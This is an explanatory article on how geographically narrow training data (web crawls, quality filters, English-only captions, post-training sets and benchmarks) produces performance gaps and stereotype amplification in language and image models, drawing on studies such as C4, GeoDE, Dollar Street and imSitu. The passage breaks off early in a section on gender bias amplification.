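# Geographically narrow training data and the amplification of stereotypes in AI systems

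## Where training data comes from and how it shapes what a model assumes

Present-day artificial intelligence systems learn from examples, which together form a training set. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns to continue text from trillions of words. An image-text model learns to match pictures with their captions. Developers take most of these examples from the public web, where people in some countries have published far more than people in others. A training set with this imbalance has a geographic skew. A model trained on it may treat the habits of the well-covered places as normal everywhere. It may also repeat stereotypes held in those places, which are generalised beliefs linking a social group to a trait, job or way of life.

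Most of the evidence is about training data that skews towards a few rich countries, above all the United States. Training sets that come strictly from one country are rarer, at least for large general-purpose models, presumably in part because developers want more text than most countries have produced. Even a national project can draw on worldwide web data. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a collection that prioritizes Dutch but includes openly licensed pages from Common Crawl, an archive of the worldwide web.

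Geographic narrowness can enter at every stage of a model's development. Developers first collect raw material, filter out what they consider low quality, and for some purposes pay people to label the rest. They then pretrain the model on large amounts of web text or images, which is the first and largest stage of training. Post-training on instructions and human preferences shapes the model's manner and its refusals. Finally, developers test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with accepted answers.

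### Collecting text

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, an American non-profit organisation that has archived web pages since 2008 and offers the archive for free. It crawls the web roughly once a month, collecting more than two billion pages each time. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found filtered versions of the archive in the training data of at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023. The crawler cannot fetch everything, so it ranks addresses, partly by how close a site is to the densely linked core of the web. Sites that few others link to are therefore likely to be crawled later. The archive also excludes pages behind a login, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out, and with them much of social media. In places where people write mostly inside apps, little of their writing will reach the archive.

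Common Crawl also publishes a table of its pages by the ending of the web address (.de for Germany, .br for Brazil). In early 2026, European endings made up 29.7% of pages, Asian ones 8.9%, South American ones 3.0% and African ones 0.6%, up from 0.03% in 2009. The table doesn't show where about 45% of pages come from, because they end in .com or .net, which belong to no continent. Most American sites are presumably among them, since North American country endings make up only 1.6% of pages.

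Web content is easier to count by language than by country, but the counts disagree. The World Bank's post *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, and W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 49.5% of websites in the same month. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates that about 20% of web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese. Part of the gap probably comes from multilingual sites, which can be counted once or once per language. For AI, the crawled pages matter more than the web as a whole, and English usually makes up nearly half of those collected in any month.

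Developers have often kept a larger share of English than that. English made up about 93% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 90% for Meta's Llama 2. More recent open collections cover far more languages, but the other languages together still have much less text than English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that FineWeb, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl, holds over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, while its companion FineWeb-2 holds over 3 trillion words across 1,868 language-script pairings.

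*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first studies to check where English training text comes from. It examined C4, a corpus of 365 million documents that Google filtered from a single web crawl in April 2019. Of 175,000 randomly chosen pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Pakistan hosted 0.06% as many and Nigeria 0.03%.

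A server's location is a poor guide to the author's, since a Lagos newspaper may rent server space in Virginia. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) instead tries to locate the publishers of 1.36 billion news articles that Common Crawl gathered between August 2016 and April 2026, using web address endings, lists of news outlets and contact pages. The United States comes first with 22.2%, followed by Germany with 5.5%, Italy with 4.5%, France with 4.1% and India with 3.9%; another 16.6% could not be placed. India has about 17% as many articles as the United States. The two corpora differ in content and language, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that server locations understated India's presence. Still, no country south of the Sahara is in the top fifteen, and only some 26,000 to 42,000 articles, depending on the language detector, are in Yoruba, which tens of millions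 of people speak.

Spelling can indicate where text comes from when its location is unknown. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings and counted them in six pretraining corpora. On average, the American spelling made up between 73% and 87% of a pair's occurrences. These figures don't measure the share of American authors, since many people elsewhere also write "color". But the smaller British share covers writing from Britain as well as from India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand, where schools, courts and newspapers adopted British conventions.

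### Where the images come from

Image-text collections come largely from the same crawls and use captions in place of labels. The most detailed account of their geography is *Where Do Images Come From?* by Basu, Bahl and colleagues (February 2026). They examined three large English-captioned sets, Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions, and chose 20 things found almost everywhere, including houses, kitchens, roads, cars, beaches and flags. They sampled up to a million captions for each thing from each set.

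Identifying the country in a caption is difficult because place names can be ambiguous. "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal, and there is a Cambridge in England and another in Massachusetts. The researchers had a language model extract any place names, then looked up the closest matches in GeoNames, a gazetteer that lists places with their countries. The model used these matches to choose the country. A separate classifier then removed images that did not show the object mentioned in the caption, such as a family portrait whose caption mentioned a house. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the method named were correct, and it found 93% of the countries it should have found.

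The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supply 48.0% of the located samples but have only about 5% of the world's people. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, supplies 3.8%, and South America supplies 1.8%. How often a country appears correlates strongly with its gross domestic product (GDP), at 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In Re-LAION, the correlations with population and income per head are far weaker, at 0.26 and 0.22.

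The 48.0% figure describes fewer than half of the captions, because it leaves out those that name no place. These make up 55% of captions in Re-LAION and 58% in the other two sets. Within Re-LAION, the share is 83% for kitchens but only 20% for flags. Nobody knows where the unlocated pictures come from. They may lean even further towards rich countries, though this is only a guess. A shop in Ohio selling kitchens has little reason to write "Ohio" in a caption, while a traveller photographing a kitchen in Morocco has good reason to name the country.

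The counting method also affects which countries rank highest. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (October 2026), Nayeem and Rafiei counted countries in five image-text datasets by plain matching of country names, nationalities, capitals and some other cities. The United States ranked first in four of them, but Iceland ranked first in Conceptual Captions, where Basu and colleagues ranked the United States and the United Kingdom highest. Plain matching will miss many captions that name a small American town but not the country, which may explain some of the difference. Even with this method, Nayeem and Rafiei still found that a country's count correlates with its national wealth, at 0.78 on average.

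Basu and colleagues also found that the language of captions affects which places a model can learn about. South America's share rises from 1.8% to 26.4% when the captions are in Spanish. They found too that more pictures of a country do not guarantee more variety. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its pictures are less diverse and mostly show mountains, views and bridges. Mexico's pictures cover a wider range of subjects, though police and migrants are prominent among them.

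### What the filters keep

Raw web pages are full of menus, spam and duplicates, so developers run them through a quality filter, an automatic rule or model that selects which pages or images enter the training set. People have to define what counts as quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages, and pages that more closely resembled those sources were more likely to be kept.

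Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They used each school's postcode to compare the scores with census data. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points above those about food. The scores did not match other measures of quality, such as literary prizes or the factual reliability of news sources. Because all the schools are American, the study shows that the filter narrows a corpus even within the United States.

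*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compares how filtering affects websites from different countries. The study inferred owners' locations from the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites, then applied ten filters that developers had used. One common set of rules, which checks things like page length, repetition and symbols, removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia, 30% from Southern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe and Northern America. This made Eastern Asian pages about 7% scarcer relative to Northern European ones, a small change compared with the imbalance in the crawl itself. Language detection can also discard English from places where people mix it with another language, because it assumes that each page is in only one language.

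Some newer filters use a language model to rate each page against a written description of good text, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. The ratings then reflect any biases that model has. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), for instance, the model sometimes marked "shut up" as toxic, and the researchers had to correct its labels by hand. For languages other than English, however, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that filters derived from English ones matched filters built specifically for those languages and introduced no English-centred bias, although scores shifted for languages outside the classifier's training. For image-text data, *FineVision* (2025) cites evidence that keeping only English pairs weakens a model's grasp of other cultures.

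### Labels, later training and tests

When people label training data, their own idea of a thing goes into the labels. Labellers can disagree even on simple questions. When Basu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to say whether a house, a shop or a valley was visible in a picture, two workers agreed 83.6% of the time on average. Labellers who all live in one place may agree more often, and in that case the data would not show that people elsewhere would have answered differently.

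Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets and come from fewer contributors. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced the origins of nearly 4,000 public datasets, most of them text collections for post-training. Organisations in North America and Europe account for 93% of the text tokens, while African and South American organisations account for less than 0.2% of the content in text, speech or video. The number of languages and countries has risen every year, but the shares have hardly changed. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one party has everything), has stayed above 0.7 with no significant improvement since 2013. These figures show where a dataset's makers are based, though they may collect text from elsewhere.

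Spelling in training data is also mostly American. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 21 public post-training datasets and found that American spellings made up 76% of some 29 million occurrences. The share was 81% in the data used to teach models which answers people prefer and which are safe.

A growing share of training data is generated by models. Longpre and colleagues found that the amount of machine-written text was less than 0.1% of the amount of text from online encyclopedias in 2020, and 10% by 2024. OpenAI's models were the most common source of the machine-written text. A developer in Jakarta who trains a model on an American chatbot's answers may therefore get a model with the chatbot's default assumptions as well as its fluency.

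The benchmarks used in testing, the last stage, could in principle catch these problems, but they also lean towards American usage. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 11 text benchmarks and found that American spellings, dates, times and units made up between 62% and 94% of the conventions they could detect. They also took correct answers to DROP, a reading test, and rewrote them with another valid spelling or date or time format. The official scorer, which requires an exact match, gave the originals 100% and the rewritten versions 33%. The sample was small (the drop of 67 points could be anything from 36 to 92), and a scorer that allows partial credit took off only 23 points. On a second benchmark, TruthfulQA, two of the three correctness measures did not change. The penalty therefore depends on the scoring rule, and a strict rule gives developers who tune a model to the benchmark a reason to tune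 it towards American usage.

### How a skewed mix becomes a default

Suppose someone asks an image generator for "a wedding" and names no country. What comes out? A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the answer depends on the data. Divide the world into two groups of countries. In the rich group, 85% of wedding photographs show a white gown; in the rest of the world, 10% do. The rich group holds 20% of the world's weddings. If photographs followed weddings, the share with a white gown would be

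0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.25.

But the rich group supplies 80% of the photographs in the training set, so the share there is

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.70.

The training data contains no false captions or pictures, but a model that reproduces it faithfully will draw a white gown in 70 of every 100 images, compared with 25 in 100 worldwide.

Many AI systems are designed to give likely answers more often than those answers appear in the training data. In language models, a setting called temperature controls this. Halving the temperature from its normal value in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. In the wedding example, this raises the probability of a white gown from 70% to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. A system that always chose the most likely answer would show a white gown every time.

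Naming a country in the prompt should help. When asked for a wedding in the second group, a faithful model draws a white gown only 10 times in 100, though it relies on a quarter as many photographs as it has for the rich group. In practice, models may follow such a request only in part. When Nayeem and Rafiei had language models write English without specifying a variety, American English dominated. Asking for British English produced more British forms but did not consistently remove the American default.

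### Performance gaps, association bias and amplification

Researchers use the word "bias" for several faults that need to be measured separately. One is a performance gap, a difference in a system's accuracy between places or groups. If a program recognises the stove in 90 of 100 Canadian kitchens and in 70 of 100 Nepali ones, it has a performance gap of 20 percentage points, whether or not its output also stereotypes Nepal.

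Association bias is a model's tendency to link a group with a trait or role, whether or not the link is accurate. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to a question-answering model built on T5, which Google had trained on C4. Each question named people of two ethnicities and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver, without giving any evidence for either answer. The model tended to give favourable answers for "Jewish" and unfavourable ones for "Arab". The researchers then counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention either group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". This is consistent with the text having caused the model's answers, but does not prove it. The difference also depended on the source of the text, and disappeared in C4's articles from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster.

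Bias amplification occurs when a model's output links a group to a trait more strongly than its training data does. The section on gender in labelled photographs gives a formula for it. Finding it requires comparing the output with the data, as Basu and colleagues did for Stable Diffusion v1.3, an image generator trained on the English part of LAION. The model tended to produce old and battered cars when prompted for cars in India, while the real pictures of Indian cars in the data showed all sorts. They made the comparison by eye and used a plainer prompt than many real captions, so it does not give a rate of amplification.

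In the wedding example, the step from 25% to 70% is geographic skew, not amplification, because at 70% the model matches its data exactly. The step from 70% to 84% is amplification. Adding photographs from the second group of countries would lower the 70%, but the model would reproduce the new mix accurately only if the temperature were also returned to its normal value.

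## Household objects: why image recognition works worse outside rich countries

Image recognition provides some of the earliest measurements of a geographic performance gap, and some of the few controlled experiments on its causes. Scoring is simple because researchers only need to check whether a program correctly names the object in a photograph, such as a stove. These programs do worse on photographs from poorer homes and from much of the world outside Europe and North America. Broader training data narrows this gap, but it helps far more with famous landmarks than with household objects. Accuracy still differed by about 30 percentage points between income groups in image-text models tested in 2025.

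### Bridegrooms and bars of soap

In the 2010s many developers trained image classifiers on ImageNet or Open Images, two free collections of labelled photographs. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) traced a sample of each collection to its countries of origin. About 45% of the ImageNet sample and 32% of the Open Images sample came from the United States, compared with about 2% from India.

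To test the effect, researchers asked crowdworkers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms and other subjects from a community the workers identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled the bridegrooms "chain mail", a kind of armour, and labelled others as cloth, an academic gown or a vestment. When the researchers mapped which parts of a picture had most influenced the answer, the maps highlighted the man's face, not his clothes, in every case they examined. It is therefore unclear whether the errors arose because the classifier had never learned what Indian wedding clothes look like.

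Shankar and colleagues also collected web pictures with location tags from 15 countries. A classifier trained on Open Images recognised American and Australian bridegrooms with consistently high confidence, but its confidence varied widely for bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan. For some other labels, confidence differed little between countries. The true gap may be larger than these tests show, because web search and another classifier helped select the pictures, and both probably favour pictures that software already recognises.

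Web pictures also show only what people choose to publish. Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of ordinary homes, largely avoids this problem. Its photographers visited families around the world and took pictures of the same everyday things in each home, such as soap, toothbrushes and stoves. The collection also gives each family's monthly consumption, adjusted for local prices. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues used the version then available, which covered 264 homes in 54 countries. They dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item", which left 117 categories, and ran six recognisers on the pictures. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a model trained only on public data. Each recogniser gave its five best guesses, and human annotators judged whether any matched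 the label.

All six image recognition systems identified household objects more accurately in richer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for families living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500. It was around 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

DeVries and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two causes. The first is that the same kind of object looks different from place to place. Several services recognised a soap dispenser in a British home as a toiletry or a soap dispenser, but a plain bar of soap in a Nepali home living on $288 a month was labelled bread, cheese, cake or "comfort food". The second is that objects appear in different settings. For example, a toothbrush in a home with no bathroom lacks the sink and tiles that surround toothbrushes in most training pictures. Aids for blind people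 use this kind of image recognition, so these errors can affect users directly.

The researchers attributed both differences to flaws in how the training data was collected. The datasets had too few pictures from Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia, and their creators had found pictures by searching the web using lists of English words. Searching the photo site Flickr for "wedding" in English and in Hindi returns visibly different weddings, and a dataset built from English searches leaves out the Hindi results.

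The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. All the annotators lived in the United States, although the researchers thought this had very little effect. Some Dollar Street labels also describe what an object is used for. In a poor home, the "refrigerator" may be a pot that keeps food cool, so a recogniser that labels it "pot" is marked wrong even though the label is reasonable.

### Photographs taken to order

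One remedy is to pay people for the missing pictures. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GeoDE*, did this through Appen, a company that recruits online workers. More than 4,500 people supplied 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, in roughly equal numbers from six regions (Africa, the Americas, Europe, East Asia, Southeast Asia and West Asia). Most of each region's pictures came from three or four countries, which in the Americas were Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Everyone received the same instructions to take new, unfiltered pictures in good light, each showing a single unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the frame. The pictures cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, excluding the researchers' time.

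The researchers first used the pictures to test CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021. It correctly identified 85.8% of the objects in European pictures and 78.7% of those in African ones, with the other regions in between. The regional gaps were much larger for individual objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and over 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa. It tended to mistake houses for religious buildings, particularly in pictures from Asia. For 31 of the 40 objects, at least one region's score fell outside the range expected by chance.

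Some low scores may reflect overlapping labels. CLIP recognised only 37% of dustbins, for instance, but the list also had a separate "waste container" category, and a person might confuse the two as well.

Next, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether GeoDE pictures help in training. They took 38,353 ImageNet pictures, replaced more than three-quarters of them with GeoDE pictures, keeping the total the same, and retrained the last layer of a classifier. Average accuracy on unseen GeoDE pictures rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, and the gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3. Part of this gain must come from training and testing on pictures taken under the same instructions. Dollar Street is a fairer test, because other photographers took its pictures for another purpose. There, average accuracy on 13 kinds of object rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light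 fixtures, but fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins and from 89% to 85% for stoves.

In a further experiment, adding pictures from one region at a time raised accuracy most in that region. Accuracy also rose for Europe, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off as the number of pictures grew.

### Training on English captions only

An image-text model learns from billions of pictures, which would cost billions of dollars at GeoDE's price per picture. Developers therefore take them from the web, and their main decision is which pictures and captions to keep. That decision affects how well the model recognizes a stove in Nepal.

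CLIP consists of two networks, as does SigLIP, a later model of the same type from Google. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, *x*, and the other turns a text into a list of equal length, *y*. Both networks scale their lists to length 1. The product *x · y* (multiply the numbers pair by pair and add up the results) then measures how well the picture and text match. Training raises *x · y* for a picture and its own caption and lowers it for a picture and someone else's caption. To label a new photograph, the model compares it with the name of every category *c* and picks

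label = the *c* for which *x · y*<sub>c</sub> is largest.

This is called zero-shot classification, because the model was not trained on that particular list of categories. Suppose a photograph of a clay stove scores 0.21 with "stove" and 0.24 with "fireplace". The model will label it "fireplace". If the training data had included more photographs of clay stoves with the word "stove" in the caption, the score for "stove" would probably have been higher.

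CLIP's developers trained it only on English captions, and many later developers did the same. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, ran a controlled test of this choice at Google DeepMind. They trained the same SigLIP model on three versions of WebLI, a large collection of captioned web pictures. The first version contained only pairs with English captions, and the second contained pairs in all languages. The third had the same pictures as the second, but with every foreign caption machine-translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion pairs, and trained three models on each version to estimate how much results vary by chance. The table gives average scores in per cent.

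| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (household objects) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE (common objects) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Google Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| MaRVL (concepts chosen by speakers of five languages) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO (finding the caption for a picture) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
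| COCO (finding the picture for a caption) | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

The English-only model had the lowest score on the first four tests and the highest on the last three. Its scores differ from the translated version's by a statistically significant amount on every test. The difference is largest for landmarks, where the English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. For household objects, the translated version scores only 1.4 points higher than the English-only model. Without translation, the gain is 0.3 points, which is within chance variation. The test uses English category names, and a model that divides its training among many languages gets less practice with English words.

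The translated worldwide data helped poor homes more than these averages show. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects in homes with incomes up to $200 a month and 62.4% in the richest group, those with $1,998 or more. The worldwide data reduced this gap from 32.5 points to 27.4, so about five-sixths of it remained. Accuracy also rose for African and South American pictures and fell for North American and European ones. DeVries and colleagues found a smaller income gap of 10 points, partly because their test counted an answer as correct if any of five guesses was right.

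Many developers kept the English filter because they judged their models mostly by ImageNet and COCO, where it raises scores. The images in both benchmarks, like images with English captions, come mainly from a few Western countries. Because the amount of training was fixed, each non-English image-caption pair also replaced an English one that would have prepared the model better for these tests. Pouget and colleagues compared more than 40 models and found that those scoring higher on such benchmarks generally scored lower on geographically diverse ones.

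A multilingual benchmark may not reveal the problem. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 pictures for each of 36 languages, with captions by native speakers. The three versions of the model did not differ significantly when tested with English captions or English translations. Pouget and colleagues looked through the pictures and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 were of cars.

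The proposed remedy is to train on the translated worldwide data first and finish with a short period on English pairs only. With English in the last sixth of training, the model scored 70.3% on ImageNet, level with the English-only model. On landmarks it scored 45.9%, 2.1 points above the English-only model but 3.6 points below the model without the English finish. The remedy therefore removes the loss on ImageNet but gives up more than half of the gain on landmarks. The opposite order worked less well, improving landmark scores but lowering ImageNet scores by about two points.

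Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training seems a better compromise. An equal mixture scored 48.3% on landmarks and 69.7% on ImageNet, keeping about four-fifths of the gain on landmarks while losing 0.7 points on ImageNet. But mixing requires training a new model, which costs more than 12 times as much as briefly training an existing one further.

### What a CLIP filter discards

A developer can drop the rule about English captions and still end up with mostly English data. Web captions are often useless ("IMG_2041", or a string of search terms), so many developers use CLIP as a quality filter. They compute *x · y* for every picture and caption and discard the pairs that score below a threshold. But CLIP was trained on English captions, so a good caption in Thai may get a low score just because of its language.

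*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited this kind of filter on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from the raw pool behind DataComp, one of the image sets whose geography Basu and colleagues later examined. The filter kept the best-scoring 30% of pairs. English made up 35.5% of captions in a random sample, and 48% of the English pairs passed. It follows that only about 20% of pairs in other languages passed, and that English makes up about 57% of the pairs kept.

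The pattern was similar for countries. Image-caption pairs from Western country domains generally passed the filter most often, and those from non-Western domains least often. Languages that were already scarce in the pool also tended to lose a larger share of their pairs, which Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification". Some of the difference may reflect real differences in caption quality between countries. When the researchers looked only at English text, a smaller gap between Western and non-Western countries sometimes remained, so language seems to account for much of the filter's geographic skew.

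The audit examined the data without training any models on it. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on 5 billion pairs selected by CLIP with one trained on 5 billion English pairs taken at random. The model trained on the CLIP selection did better on Western-oriented tests but worse on tests of cultural diversity. Pairs selected by the researchers' own filter, which was trained on multilingual web data, also led to worse results on the diversity tests, so replacing CLIP with a multilingual filter may not be enough.

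Translating captions before filtering has given better results. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the DataComp pool, about a third of them in English. English pairs dominated the best-scoring fifth when they filtered the original captions, but pairs from other languages formed the majority when they translated everything into English first. The two selections were the same size but shared only about two-thirds of their pictures.

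The model trained on the second selection did better on both tests. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.6% to 32.9%, and accuracy in the weakest region of GeoDE rose from 68.8% to 70.9%. The scores are low because the models and training sets were small. In a comparison with a slightly looser filter, accuracy rose in all six GeoDE regions, by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 in Africa. Translating the captions of the first selection without choosing new pictures made the model worse on both tests, so most of the benefit must come from the new pictures.

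This seems to contradict the trade-off that Pouget and colleagues found, where translated worldwide data lowered the ImageNet score. The supply of English pairs probably explains the difference. WebLI has enough for a model to train for a long time without repeating any. Nguyen and colleagues had a much smaller pool, and their best English-only selection contained just 16 million pairs, so the model had to see them repeatedly. When good English pairs run short, a model gains more from new pictures from countries such as Turkey or Japan than from seeing the same American pictures again.

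### More data and rarer languages

Even if images of poor homes are rare on the web, a large enough crawl might contain many of them. Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times the size of the largest collections developers had previously described. They drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs and trained models of three sizes on each. Every model processed 100 billion examples, including repeats, so training on the smallest subset repeated it 100 times.

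Training on 100 billion different image-text pairs instead of 10 billion made no significant difference on the usual Western-oriented tests. It did significantly improve results on culturally diverse tests, but mostly on geolocalisation, a task in which a model learns from ten examples per place to tell where a picture was taken. On Dollar Street pictures, the largest model's accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.3% at this task, but only from 51.4% to 52.6% at naming the objects. The improvement in naming objects was not much larger than the model's 0.7-point gain on ImageNet.

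Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduces disparities in error. Their figures support this fairly well for GeoDE, where the gap between regions narrowed for all three models as the data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs. For the largest model, it fell from 3.0 points to 2.7. The evidence for income is weaker. On Dollar Street, the disparity fell steadily only for the smallest model, from 32.5 points with 1 billion pairs to 29.0 with 100 billion. For the largest, it was essentially unchanged, at 32.2, 33.0 and 32.1 points for the three data sizes.

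Some languages are very rare even in a collection of 100 billion pairs. Telugu accounts for 0.036% and Maori for 0.001%. Wang and colleagues raised seven such languages to 1% each, a thousandfold increase for Maori, and left the remaining 93% as it was. The model became much better at matching pictures with captions in these languages and slightly worse in the common ones. It also improved on the cultural diversity tests. This method takes less work than collecting new pictures, but it mostly repeats pictures that speakers of these languages have already put online.

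In Meta's *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) took the idea of balance further and dropped both the English rule and the CLIP filter. Instead, they compiled lists of concepts in more than 300 languages from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and searched the captions for those concepts. A cap then limits the common ones. If the cap is 170,000 and a concept appears in 1.7 million captions, each match gives its image-caption pair a one-in-ten chance of entering the training set. Pairs that match a rare concept always enter. Each language has its own cap, because one that suits English would let a few common concepts dominate a smaller language.

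About 44% of the resulting pairs were in English, so Chuang and colleagues trained the worldwide model on 2.3 times as many examples as the English-only one to keep the amount of English training constant. With their largest model, ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.3% instead of showing the usual drop. A smaller model still lost 0.7 points, so the drop seems to depend partly on whether a model has enough capacity for the extra material.

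Landmark recognition improved greatly, from 52.8% to 69.0%. Household objects did not follow. On Dollar Street, accuracy went from 37.2% to 37.9%, and on GeoDE it stayed at 93.4%, where there is little room left to improve. A model trained only on non-English pairs did slightly worse on Dollar Street than the English-only one, at 35.7%. (These scores are well below those that Pouget and colleagues reported for the same collection, so only comparisons within each study are safe.)

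The contrast with landmarks is not very surprising, because people photograph the Milad Tower and write its name beside the picture, often in Persian, so a worldwide crawl will find it. Few people in any country publish captioned photos of dish soap, and the photos that do exist were probably posted by sellers.

All these models match pictures with short texts. Wang and colleagues also built their image networks into PaliGemma, a model that writes text about pictures, and found no consistent benefit from the larger dataset across PaliGemma's tasks. None of these studies tested the much more capable chatbots of 2026, which may well do better on a photograph of a Nepali kitchen.

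### Country, income or the photograph itself

Poor countries have more poor homes, where rooms may be dimmer and more cluttered. If image recognisers are less accurate on dark, crowded pictures, or on worn and improvised objects, the accuracy gap between countries could have little to do with where training data comes from.

Poor photography cannot explain the whole gap. GeoDE's photographers all followed the same rules on light, framing and focus, and CLIP still did about 7 points worse on African pictures than on European ones. The pictures of bridegrooms from Hyderabad came from the web, like the classifier's training pictures, and no one reports that they were taken in dark rooms in poor homes.

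Income alone does not explain the regional figures either. In GeoDE, CLIP scored 84.4% on pictures from the Americas (mostly Argentina, Colombia and Mexico) and 79.9% on pictures from East Asia (mostly China, Japan and South Korea). The ImageNet classifier also did better on the Americas, scoring 68.6% compared with 63.3% for East Asia. Yet Japan and South Korea are much richer than the three Latin American countries. The gap more likely comes from differences in what homes and objects look like, or in how often they appear in the training data.

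The experiment by Pouget and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the training data matters. They tested every model on the same photographs with the same labels, so light, clutter and odd labels could not have caused the income gap to change from 32.5 to 27.4 points. At least those 5 points therefore depend on the training data. Some of the other 27 may come from the photographs, and some from labels such as the "refrigerator" that is really a pot. But much could still be due to training data, because web data from around the world is not the same as data from all kinds of homes. A family in Lagos or Lima that posts pictures of its kitchen is likely to be better off than most of its neighbours.

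DeVries and colleagues also report signs that income affects accuracy independently of geography. GeoDE cannot show how strong this effect is, because its workers needed a phone and an app and probably included few very poor people. Comparing rich and poor homes within one country, with the same camera and labels checked by local people, would separate the causes better than comparing countries.

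Country and income both seem to matter, and a wider web crawl helps more with differences between countries than with differences in income. The GeoDE result is more promising for poor homes, since fewer than 30,000 commissioned photographs raised accuracy on Dollar Street by 9 points. However, that experiment used a simple classifier, covered only 13 kinds of object, and did not report results by income.

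### Gender associations at larger scale

More data also did little to reduce gender bias. Wang and colleagues had their models choose whether "male" or "female" better fitted random ImageNet pictures, regardless of what the pictures showed. An unbiased model should choose each about equally often, but theirs chose "male" about 85% of the time, and that share hardly changed when the training data grew from 1 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs.

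The models then had to choose between two occupations for portraits of men and women, such as nurse or doctor, secretary or manager, and librarian or scientist. The association bias this test measures did not decrease when the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs. A larger sample of the web contains more rare objects, but it presumably shows men and women in much the same roles as a smaller one.

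## Gender in labelled photographs: how a model exaggerates a pattern in its data

The models in the previous section that matched men and women with different occupations may simply have repeated patterns found on the web. Other models have exaggerated the patterns in their training data, which is called bias amplification. In one set of labelled photographs, 67% of the people cooking are women, but a model trained on it labelled 84% of the cooks in new photographs as women.

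Part of the exaggeration comes from having the model always give the most likely answer. Developers can remove much of this exaggeration with little loss of accuracy. But the pattern in the data remains, and it may not hold in the places where people use the model.

### Cooks in the imSitu photographs

The cooking example comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017). They used imSitu, a collection of web photographs in which each picture is labelled with a verb, such as "cooking", and a list of who or what fills each role, such as the agent (the person cooking). They dropped verbs that rarely involve people, such as "wagging", which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 pictures. The labels record only two genders, as the annotators perceived them.

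For each verb, the researchers computed a bias score, which is one gender's share of the pictures:

*b*(cooking, man) = *c*(cooking, man) ÷ [*c*(cooking, man) + *c*(cooking, woman)]

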